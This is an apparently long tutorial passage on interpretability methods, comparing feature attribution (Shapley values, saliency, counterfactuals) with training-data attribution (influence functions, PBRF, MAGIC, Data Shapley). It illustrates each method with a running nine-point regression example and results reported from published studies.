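Removal-based methods measure how the output changes when features are missing. To compute Shapley values, which come from game theory, one starts with every feature removed, adds the features back one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. SHAP is a widely used method for approximating these values.

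A model still needs a number for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing it with a baseline value. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values for the query are (1, 0), the same as gradient times input. If the baseline is instead the average training input, (0.556, 0.556), the prediction starts at 1.111, rises to 1.556 when we restore the first feature and falls to 1 when we restore the second. The scores are then +0.444 and −0.556, and restoring the features in the opposite order gives the same result. The second feature, which scored 0 before, now has the larger score in absolute terms because its value of 0 is 0.556 below average. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines, so a reader needs to know which baseline the method used.

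### Finding a small change that alters the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. They argue that such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without needing to understand the model's internal logic.

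The search for a counterfactual resembles training with the roles reversed. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights to fit it. The counterfactual search keeps the weights fixed and looks for a new input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + distance between x and x′

where x is the query, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The method raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Starting the search from several random points can produce several different counterfactuals.

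Which counterfactual is closest depends on how we measure distance. To get a prediction of 0.5 in the nine-point example, we could move the query to (0.5, 0) or to (1, −0.5). If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, these two points are equally close. If it is the sum of the squared changes, the closest counterfactual is (0.75, −0.25), which changes both features. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute changes because they tend to alter fewer features. They also divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. This scaling doesn't work here because more than half the values of each feature equal the median, so the deviation is zero.

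A poor choice of distance can produce unrealistic changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for input changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With plain squared distance, the search returned an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student who had 3.7. After they rescaled the features, it returned 3.5 and a lower exam score. For Black students, the search also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the predictions are independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the output, and others might involve race.

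Images are even harder to explain this way, because the same kind of search can find adversarial perturbations, which are changes that people barely notice but that alter the predicted label. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images fall just outside the range of real images, and they consider counterfactuals unreliable for such data until researchers can describe that range better.

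Even a realistic counterfactual doesn't explain why the model learned the rule it reveals. Ross recounts a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Deleting asthma from a patient's record would expose this rule by raising the predicted risk. The model learned the rule from training data in which hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A list of influential patients might help a doctor find this reason, but only if the doctor knew how the hospital had treated them.

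### Where a feature's weight comes from

If we remove D and retrain, the first feature's weight falls from 1 to 0.5, and gradient times input changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). The first feature still gets all the credit, although the prediction is now correct. A saliency map that shows only relative importance would look the same for both models.

We have to look at the training examples to find out where the weight came from. In linear regression, each fitted weight is a sum with one term per training example. Each term is the example's label multiplied by a number that depends only on the training inputs.

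| Examples | Contribution to the first weight, each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four at (1, 0) | +0.104 | +0.417 |
| Four at (0, 1) | −0.021 | −0.083 |
| D | +0.667 | +0.667 |
| All nine | | 1 |

Saliency identifies the feature the model used, and this breakdown traces two-thirds of that feature's weight to D. Removing D lowers the weight by only 0.5, so, as with representer points, D's share differs from the effect of removing it.

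### Removing columns and removing rows

Training data can be written as a table in which each row is an example and each column is a feature. In their course slides *Instance explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) compare removal-based feature explanations to holding out columns, and training-data attribution to holding out rows. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to other techniques.

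| Technique | Applied to the query's features | Applied to the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Occlusion, which covers part of an image | Leave-one-out |
| Average an item's effect over all subsets | Shapley values | Data Shapley |
| Take a gradient at one point | Input gradient | Dot product or cosine of two loss gradients |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients, from a baseline input to the query | TracIn, from the start of training to the end |
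| Fit a linear model to the results of many removals | LIME, which removes parts of the input | Datamodels, which remove training examples |

Zhang and colleagues add a third family, component attribution, which scores parts of the network such as neurons or layers. One way to do this is to alter a part and measure how the output changes. They argue that the three families differ mainly in what they score rather than in how they calculate the scores, and that a technique from one family can suggest new methods in another.

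Removing a feature from the query is only partly like removing a training example. Removing the feature takes one new prediction, while removing the example takes a new training run. We can also leave an example out of the average loss, but a removed feature needs a replacement value. Deleting a feature from all the training data and retraining is different from removing it from the query alone. In the nine-point example, the query's second feature is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. If we delete that feature from all the training data and retrain, the first weight has to account for more of D's label, and the query's prediction rises from 1 to 1.2.

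Randomness also affects the two approaches differently. A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same altered input. Some feature methods use random samples, but their scores get closer to a fixed value as more samples are used. The measured effect of removing a training example, however, can vary between training runs, as probably happened in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment.

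Training examples often far outnumber features, which matters most for methods that consider subsets. In the nine-point example, the query's two features have four subsets, while the nine training examples have 512. Covert and Lee write that exact Shapley values for training data are intractable even with 100 examples, which have more than 10³⁰ subsets.

Similar techniques can still lead to different conclusions about a prediction, and Zhang and colleagues leave open when feature, data and component scores should support or contradict one another. They also acknowledge the view that the three fields should continue to develop separately because each has its own aims and competing methods. For example, data attribution is one of several competing ways to select training data, which feature attribution isn't used for.

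### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this problem.

The first test replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. The map should then change substantially. Hanawa and colleagues later adapted this test to rankings of training examples. The second test trains a network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network memorises more than 95% of the shuffled labels but does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

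Input gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the images for the network trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

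Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. But the correlation between the original and new scores, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that someone looking at the picture could easily have missed.

The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. If we gave the nine-point model random weights of 0.3 and −0.7, its input gradient would change from (1, 1) to (0.3, −0.7), but gradient times input would be (0.3, 0). The second feature scores zero whatever the weights are, because its value is zero. The black background of a handwritten digit also always scores zero, so the digit's shape shows up in the map for any network. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled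 the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

Later accounts, such as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), treat passing the tests as a necessary condition for any explanation method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as passing fully and notes that the numerical measures sometimes disagreed with the pictures. Researchers still use the weight test, for example on an image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing the weight test proves little on its own, since a method that drew random maps would also pass.

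### Comparing saliency with influence on text

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov compared saliency maps with influence functions on two language tasks: judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference). They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 examples for each task and scored the words in each query by gradient times input.

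They first checked the influence scores by removing a tenth of the training data and retraining the model. Removing the examples with the highest scores lowered the model's confidence in its original predictions by 6.0 percentage points on the reviews and 11.6 on inference. Random removal lowered it by 1.7 points on the reviews and had almost no effect on inference. The scores therefore identified groups of examples that affected the model's confidence, but the test doesn't check the score of any single example.

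The next experiment examined training examples that contained the query's most salient word and had the predicted label. On the reviews, these examples were generally more influential than those that shared a less salient word, but on the inference task they were generally less influential.

They then deleted one word from each query and counted how many of the most influential training examples stayed the same. Deleting the word that most supported the prediction should change that set of examples the most.

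| Word deleted from the query | Reviews: top 0.1% of examples that stayed the same | Inference: top 0.1% of examples that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most opposing | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The results on reviews matched the expectation, but on inference the most opposing word had the larger effect. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods can explain an inference prediction very differently. They suggest that highlighting single words works for sentiment, where one word can determine the answer, but not for inference, which depends on how words in the two sentences relate.

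The disagreement doesn't show that either method is wrong. A model can rely on a word in the query even if it didn't learn to do so from training examples containing that word. BERT had also learned a lot about language before fine-tuning, and the influence scores covered only the fine-tuning examples. The samples were also small, with 50 reviews and 30 sentence pairs.

Training examples have a clear advantage when a pattern is present throughout the query. The 30 sentence pairs came from HANS, a test set that exposes models that rely on word overlap. In each pair, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting can't reveal this reliance. Training pairs vary in how much they overlap, so a reader can see whether the influential ones overlap more than the rest. For one HANS query, the top supporting example was a pair in which both sentences read "Because you're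 having fun."

To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to each query's influence scores and the word overlap in the training pairs. The curve's coefficient is positive if the pairs at both extremes of influence have more overlap than those in the middle. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 on HANS and 0.00065 on ordinary sentence pairs. When they added "not" to the second sentence of HANS pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and the coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to +0.0003.

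The coefficient on HANS was almost the same whether the model predicted "follows" or "does not follow". Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model still recognised the overlap when it predicted "does not follow". It could also mean that queries with high overlap produce gradients similar to those of training pairs with high overlap, whatever the model predicts. Han and colleagues caution that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model used it.

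### Marking the influential parts of a training example

Readers of a list of influential examples still have to work out which part of each example mattered. Training-feature attribution is meant to mark that part automatically. One version differentiates the influence score with respect to the training example's features, which shows how a slight change to each feature would change the score.

In the nine-point example, D's influence score is −1.5, and the score's derivatives with respect to D's first and second features are −1.125 and +1.125. Raising the first feature slightly makes D more harmful to the query, while raising the second makes it less harmful because the second weight then accounts for more of D's large label. To predict the effect of moving D from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) and retraining, we divide the first derivative by nine, reverse its sign and multiply by the change of 0.1.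 The predicted rise in the query's loss is 0.0125, and the actual rise is 0.0115. Koh and Liang used the same derivative in 2017 to find small changes to training images that would cause errors.

Multiplied by D's feature values, these derivatives add up to 0 rather than the score of −1.5, so they don't divide the score into shares. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) gives a formula for linear models that divides the prediction, rather than the influence score, into shares. It splits D's contribution of 0.667 into +0.833 from D's first feature and −0.167 from its second.

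In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) used training-feature attribution to look for artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in the task the data is meant to represent. Film reviews, for example, sometimes contain a rating such as "8/10". A BERT classifier trained on 5,000 reviews relied on these ratings, since reversing them in 100 test reviews, so that 9 became 1, flipped 34% of its predictions.

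For each test review, the researchers checked whether a method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. The combined methods took the most and least influential training examples, marked the top word in each and counted which words came up most often. Another version trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups of examples apart by their words.

| Method | Test reviews for which a number was in the top five |
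|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Input gradients on the test review | 64% |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% |
| Relative influence, with every word in a review counted equally | 0% |
| Relative influence, with words marked by gradients | 98% |
| Feature similarity, with words marked by gradients | 84% |
| Relative influence, with the word classifier | 48% |
| Feature similarity, with the word classifier | 99% |

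The best combinations beat highlighting alone, but results varied widely depending on which methods were combined. Relative influence alone scored 0%, but the comparison was harsh because it counted every word equally, which favours common words. A person reading the reviews might have noticed the ratings.

On HANS, the researchers checked whether the top marked word in a training pair appeared in both sentences. It did in 72–81% of pairs selected by similarity and 38–40% of those selected by relative influence, compared with 17% for random words. Selecting by similarity therefore exposed the overlap more often, even though similarity doesn't estimate the effect of training on an example.

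Pezeshkpour and colleagues then looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. In a data set of toxic tweets, they noticed nothing unusual when they read the influential examples, but marking the words inside those examples pointed to "white", "you", "is" and punctuation such as "!". To check whether these affected predictions, they masked each one in the test tweets that contained it and reran the model. Masking "white" flipped 33.3% of the predictions and masking "you" flipped 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. In a small trial on reviews with planted artifacts, nine graduate students identified the artifacts 47% of the time with marked training examples, 32% with highlighted test reviews and 4% with unmarked training examples.

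The method works only if the developer has test cases that expose the fault. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this its biggest caveat, because every review in their rating test contained a rating.

Bacha and George apply the same idea to images. They rank training images by gradient cosine and differentiate that score with respect to each pixel. The region that matters most depends on the query. In a training photograph of a dog and a person, it is the dog for a query labelled "dog" and the person for a query labelled "person".

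To test the maps, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of an image, replaced the rest with the data set's average and trained the network for one more step on the result. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the query's loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The difference was not statistically significant when they kept 70%. The network had not trained on these images before, so the test, like Schoenegger and Roth's extra training step, doesn't show where the network's existing knowledge came from.

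In another experiment, they added a red square to every training photograph of a sheep but to no photographs of cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the problem. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the pixel maps highlighted the squares.

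Some methods limited to the query can detect a feature that is absent from it, although Bacha and George argue that they cannot. In the nine-point example, the query's second feature is zero, but the input gradient for that feature is still 1. A counterfactual search could also add a red square to the photograph, though it might never try one among so many possible pixel changes. Once the developer has noticed the square in the training images, they can paste it onto the misclassified sheep and see whether the label changes.

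## Does a high influence score show that an example caused the prediction?

A high influence score doesn't always show that a training example caused the prediction, meaning that the output would have been different without it. The score may not match the result of retraining, retraining may give a different result each time, or removing a single example may be a poor test of cause. Someone who sees an example at the top of an influence ranking will probably take it for a cause, and Koh and Liang encourage this reading by describing the top-scoring training points as "responsible" for a prediction.

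### Scores and retraining in deep networks

In early tests, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, and the correlation for one small neural network was 0.86. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) checked whether this held for other networks.

In one study, researchers began with a network for classifying iris flowers, small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. These errors can't come from approximating the Hessian, because the researchers computed it exactly.

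They then tested larger image classifiers. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss, removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, and continued training from the existing parameters. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual changes in loss.

| Network | Digits, with weight decay | Digits, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
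|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.95 | 0.41 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The small network in the first row resembles the one Koh and Liang used, so their success came from a favourable case. The other rows show no simple pattern. Weight decay helped LeNet a lot but slightly hurt VGG13. The correlation also depended on the test image. For LeNet on digits, it was 0.83 for the image with the highest loss and only 0.28 for one with a typical loss. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two random test images were below 0.15.

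Researchers did not agree on the reason. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered it still unclear. They examined both the scores and the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate them.

### A question about a model that stays close to its predictions

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explained the gap between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining differently, by splitting it into five parts. The nine-point example shows two of them if we remove D and use damping with λ = 1/3.

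| Part of the gap | How the influence estimate differs from retraining | In the nine-point example |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | It describes training that continues from the trained parameters, not from new random ones | No gap, because there is only one minimum |
| Proximity | Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters | Both weights fall to 0.714 instead of 0.5 |
| Non-convergence | It leaves out changes that would come merely from training for longer | No gap, because training reached the minimum |
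| Linearization | It replaces a curve with a straight line | The estimate is 0.778 instead of 0.714 |
| Solver | It uses an approximate value of H⁻¹g | No gap, because we can invert H exactly |

A warm-start gap appears if we train on the eight ordinary examples without D, which gives weights of 0.5, and then remove the four at (1, 0). The remaining examples don't involve the first weight, so further training doesn't change it. Continuing from the existing weights leaves the first weight and the query's prediction at 0.5, while starting again from zero leaves both at 0. Large neural networks have many directions like this, in which the data don't determine the parameters and the result depends on the starting point.

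Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps rather than errors, because they come from asking a different question. The last two are errors of calculation. Across networks for images, text and numerical data, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement, and the calculation errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The role of the starting point is disputed, because Basu and colleagues had reported similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from the trained parameters.

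The question that influence functions do answer involves a modified training problem. Its solution is the set of parameters that minimises

average mismatch with the model's current outputs − (1/n) × loss on example i + (λ/2) × squared distance from the current parameters

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they are now, even where they are wrong. The second pushes the model to fit example i worse, and the third keeps the parameters from moving far. Bae and colleagues call the solution, as a function of the weight on example i, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). *Bregman* refers to how they measure the mismatch between the new and current outputs. For squared loss, this is the squared difference between them.

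Researchers removed random training examples from a set of handwritten digits and compared the predicted changes in a test image's loss with three kinds of ground truth.

| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | With retraining from the trained parameters | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
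| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They deleted only 20 examples for each model, so the low and negative correlations are imprecise, but the contrast with the last column is still clear.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what people assume, and so are not fragile. They argue that most uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need an exact match with retraining. They prefer the PBRF to retraining for a network that stopped training early, because retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with that of extra training. The PBRF is also the modified training problem that *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used to judge accuracy.

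The change of question matters more to someone reading a list of examples as an explanation. The score now supports a claim like "if we adjusted this finished model to fit the example slightly worse, while keeping its other outputs nearly the same, its loss on the query would rise". Retraining could lead the model to learn different features, or to learn the same ones from other data, and the PBRF rules out large changes of this kind by design. A photographer who asks whether a model would have produced a certain image without their photographs in the training data is asking about retraining, so a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF doesn't answer their question.

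### Differentiating through the training run

A more direct approach is to calculate how the final model depends on each example's weight throughout training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this dependence exactly. It treats training as one long calculation with fixed initial parameters and a fixed batch order. Each example has a weight of 1, and the method computes how a small change in that weight would affect the final model's loss on the query.

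The calculation runs backwards from the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters. At each training step, it computes how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the loss, then passes the derivative back through the update to the step before. Adding up an example's effects over all the steps gives its derivative, called a metagradient. The method needs neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single metagradient predicts the effect of removing any subset of the training data, because the individual effects add up.

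To test such predictions, researchers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and record each model's loss on the query. They also predict each loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples left out. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded losses. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

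In tests that removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The older methods TRAK and EK-FAC reached at most about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. Part of this difference may arise because the methods estimate different quantities. EK-FAC, for example, approximates the PBRF, whereas the test measures the effect of repeating the same training run without some of the data.

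The LDS measures how well a method ranks the effects of removing data, not how accurately it predicts their size. If we remove each of the nine examples in turn, the influence scores rank the nine effects perfectly, so their LDS is 1, even though the predicted change for D is impossibly large. MAGIC would make the same prediction for D if training ran to the minimum, because its derivative there is the influence score divided by nine. MAGIC calculates the slope exactly, but it still extrapolates along that slope in a straight line. Its LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. At least when they removed 1%, its predicted losses were close to the true ones in absolute terms, while the older methods' predictions were the wrong order of magnitude.

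MAGIC is accurate, but it needs a separate calculation for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight doesn't make the derivative jump. Standard training methods often aren't smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out anything the model learned in those steps.

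Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study methods that also follow training but need less computation. For their ground truth, they leave an example out of one training step, keep it in every other step, and measure the change in the final loss. This differs from the usual leave-one-out effect.

Leaving an example out of one training step can have a very different effect from leaving it out permanently. Suppose the nine-point model has reached its weights of (1, 1) and continues to take gradient steps of size 1 on all nine examples. Leaving D out of one step lowers both weights by 0.222. D is included again from the next step on, and each step shrinks this drop to a third of its size, so after five steps it is 0.0009. Leaving D out permanently lowers both weights by 0.5. If we add up the effects of leaving D out of every step separately,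 we get 0.222 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 0.333, which is the influence function's estimate from the derivation.

Deng and colleagues attribute much of the error in these methods to formulas that, like TracIn's, assume plain gradient descent, when developers train most modern models with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation with the measured effects for the usual formula and for a corrected one.

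| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
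| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. A higher learning rate means larger steps, which make the straight-line approximation worse. The errors accumulate over the rest of training, so the estimates are least reliable for examples the model saw early. A method that is accurate on one training run may therefore be inaccurate on another run of the same model with larger steps.

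### When chance changes more than the example does

All these tests treat the result of retraining as the correct answer. But two networks trained on identical data can differ, because developers usually initialise the parameters at random and shuffle the order of the examples. If that variation is larger than the effect of removing one example, the result of a single retraining run mostly reflects chance.

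Basu and colleagues saw this on ImageNet when they trained their network for two more passes through the complete data. Its overall accuracy rose only from 92.30% to 92.34%, but the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. The extra training alone could therefore outweigh the effect of removing an image, which makes the low correlations on ImageNet hard to interpret.

Ilyas and Engstrom express the problem as a split in the expected error. If f is the query's loss after one training run and f̂ is a method's prediction of it, then

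average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

where the averages are over random training runs on the same data. A better attribution method can reduce the first term. No method can reduce the second, because that variation doesn't come from the data.

Averaging over many runs can reveal small effects, but the number of runs needed is large. Suppose that removing an example changes the query's average loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. To measure that change with a standard error of half its size, we would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues cite earlier work that questioned whether removing a single example has a statistically significant effect in modern neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues,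 drawing on a 2025 paper by Mlodozeniec and others, likewise list sensitivity to randomness in retraining as an objection to the leave-one-out effect, even when it is computed exactly.

One response is to explain the distribution of models that training could produce. Datamodels predict the mean result of many runs, but we could also compare other features of the distribution. Suppose that 30% of networks trained with an example misclassify the query, but only 10% of those trained without it do. We could say that the example made the mistake more likely, much as smoking makes lung cancer more likely. We couldn't say that it caused the mistake in a particular network, because that network might have made the same mistake without it.

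MAGIC instead removes the randomness by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data. Removing an example means setting its weight to zero in its batches and leaving everything else in place, so the variance term is zero. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people usually want to know about the particular model they have, which this version addresses and an average does not. They add that averaging accurate single-model predictions over many random starts would recover the average effect, but the effect on any one model can't be worked out from the average.

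Holding the randomness of the training run fixed makes the counterfactual precise but narrow. If the developer had shuffled the data differently, another example might have had the largest effect on the same query. Someone deciding which examples to delete before training a new model needs the average effect across runs, because the new run will have its own random start. The effect in the fixed run is more relevant to someone asking why an existing model made an error, but measuring it requires a record of the initial parameters and data order, which outsiders rarely have.

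### Redundant examples

Even an exact leave-one-out effect can fail to show what the data contributed. The four training examples at (1, 0) are identical, so when we remove one, the other three make up for most of its effect. The table shows what happens as we remove more of them and refit the model each time.

| Examples at (1, 0) removed | Query's prediction | Actual rise in the query's loss | Rise predicted by adding up influence scores |
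|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.132 | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 1.357 | 0.242 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 1.833 | 0.764 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.375 | 0.208 |

Removing the four examples one at a time raises the loss by a total of 0.298, but removing them together raises it by 4.375, almost 15 times as much. Without them, only D constrains the first weight, and training raises it to 3.5, which fits D's label exactly. Removing the four together changes the loss 35 times as much as removing D, but a reader who saw only the individual effects, 0.074 for each of the four and −0.125 for D, would conclude that D mattered most.

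Philosophers call the same difficulty overdetermination. On a simple counterfactual account, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, this account implies that neither stone caused the damage, which is plainly wrong.

The nine-point example becomes a strict case of overdetermination if we leave out D. The other eight examples give weights of 0.5, and the query's prediction is correct. Removing any one example at (1, 0) changes nothing, because the other three still fix the first weight at 0.5. Each of these four examples also has an influence score of zero, because the model fits it perfectly and its gradient is therefore zero. But if we remove all four and retrain from zero weights, the prediction drops to 0. Testing the examples one at a time therefore shows no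 effect, even though the model learned the answer from these four.

One repair from the philosophical literature is to count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough to produce the outcome. Each example at (1, 0) passes this test, since that example and the four at (0, 1) together are enough to produce the correct prediction, and those at (0, 1) alone are not. Data Shapley is similar because it measures an example's effect within many subsets of the data. If we restore D and average each one's effect over every order in which the four examples could be removed, while the other five stay, each of the four receives 4.375 / 4 = 1.094 instead of 0.074. However, this number no longer measures the effect of removing one example from the actual training set.

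Real training data is full of such redundancy, because many documents repeat the same fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. In one task, the model learned functions that always return the same value. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only about 45% of the 50 highest-ranked documents were the right ones. For TRAK, the figure fell from about 90% to below 10%.

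Yu and colleagues treat these results as failures of the attribution methods, and explain them partly by the fact that a token's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident about it. But the shrinking gradient may also reflect real redundancy in the training data. When 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one may make almost no difference, so a low score for each can be a correct estimate of its leave-one-out effect. Those low scores would not show that the model failed to learn the fact from the 50 documents together.

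### Attribution to groups

The natural remedy is to ask about the 50 documents together. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers, and found that they generally preferred attribution to groups of training examples over single ones. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of a group to get reliable ground truth on large data sets, since removing more data has a larger effect relative to random variation.

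But influence functions become less accurate as the group grows, so they are worst at predicting the removals whose effects are easiest to distinguish from noise. The standard way to estimate a group's effect is to add up its examples' scores. In the nine-point example, this gives 0.208 for the four examples at (1, 0), a twentieth of the actual effect. In 2017, Koh and Liang described large changes as an open problem, such as measuring how all the patients from one hospital affect a model. Bae and colleagues later found that the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the training data.

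A high LDS is little evidence that a method accounts for redundancy. If an example appears four times in the training data and the test removes a random 1% of the data, the chance that it removes all four copies is about one in 100 million. Some copies almost always remain, so the test measures how well summed scores predict the effect of removing data when those copies can make up for the missing ones. A method could do nearly perfectly on it and still miss the effect of deleting every copy. Detecting redundancy requires choosing the group deliberately and retraining without it.

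Choosing the group is difficult because even nine examples form 511 possible groups, and a real data set has far too many to test. A developer therefore needs a reason to suspect a particular group, such as a shared source or repeated wording. A ranking of single examples can suggest where to look, but it may miss the members of a redundant group because each has a small score.

### What a score allows someone to say

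A training example can also have a large effect without being the source of the problem. Koh and Liang created such a case with hospital records, using a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten in the training data had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then made mistakes on many children in the test set.

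For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were the most influential patients, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next. The three who had returned were harmful to the prediction, and the one who had not was helpful. The scores identified the right part of the data, and because the model was a logistic regression, they were probably accurate. But the researchers had caused the fault by deleting the records of 20 other children, which could not appear in the ranking because an influence function scores only examples in the training set. Someone who saw only the list might have blamed three genuine records and removed them, when the remedy was to add records of more children.

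A high influence score supports the claim that, under the same training procedure, giving the example slightly less weight would raise the model's loss on the query. For a deep network with damping, the claim must also include the condition that the model stays close to its current outputs. The claim that the model would have answered differently without the example is stronger and needs a retraining experiment. If that claim is about the training procedure rather than one particular run, the experiment needs several random starts.

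We have done that experiment for D. Training has only one possible result here, and removing D corrects the prediction, so D caused the error. But D is not the only cause of the prediction, because without the four examples at (1, 0) the model would have predicted 3.5.

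## Do the top-ranked examples contain what the reader thinks they contain?

A reader of a list of influential training examples usually looks for a property the examples share and takes it as the reason for the output. That reason can be wrong even if the scores are accurate. The reader may notice a property in two or three examples that most of the list lacks. Or the examples may all have the property but affect the model through something else they share.

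An influence score depends on an example's gradient, and very different examples can have the same gradient. Suppose we want to add an example at (0.5, 0) with a label of −0.5 to the nine-point data. The model predicts 0.5 for it, so its error is 1 and its gradient is 1 × (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 0). Each example at (1, 0) has the same gradient, so the new example gets the same score as they do, +0.469, even though neither its input nor its label matches the query's.

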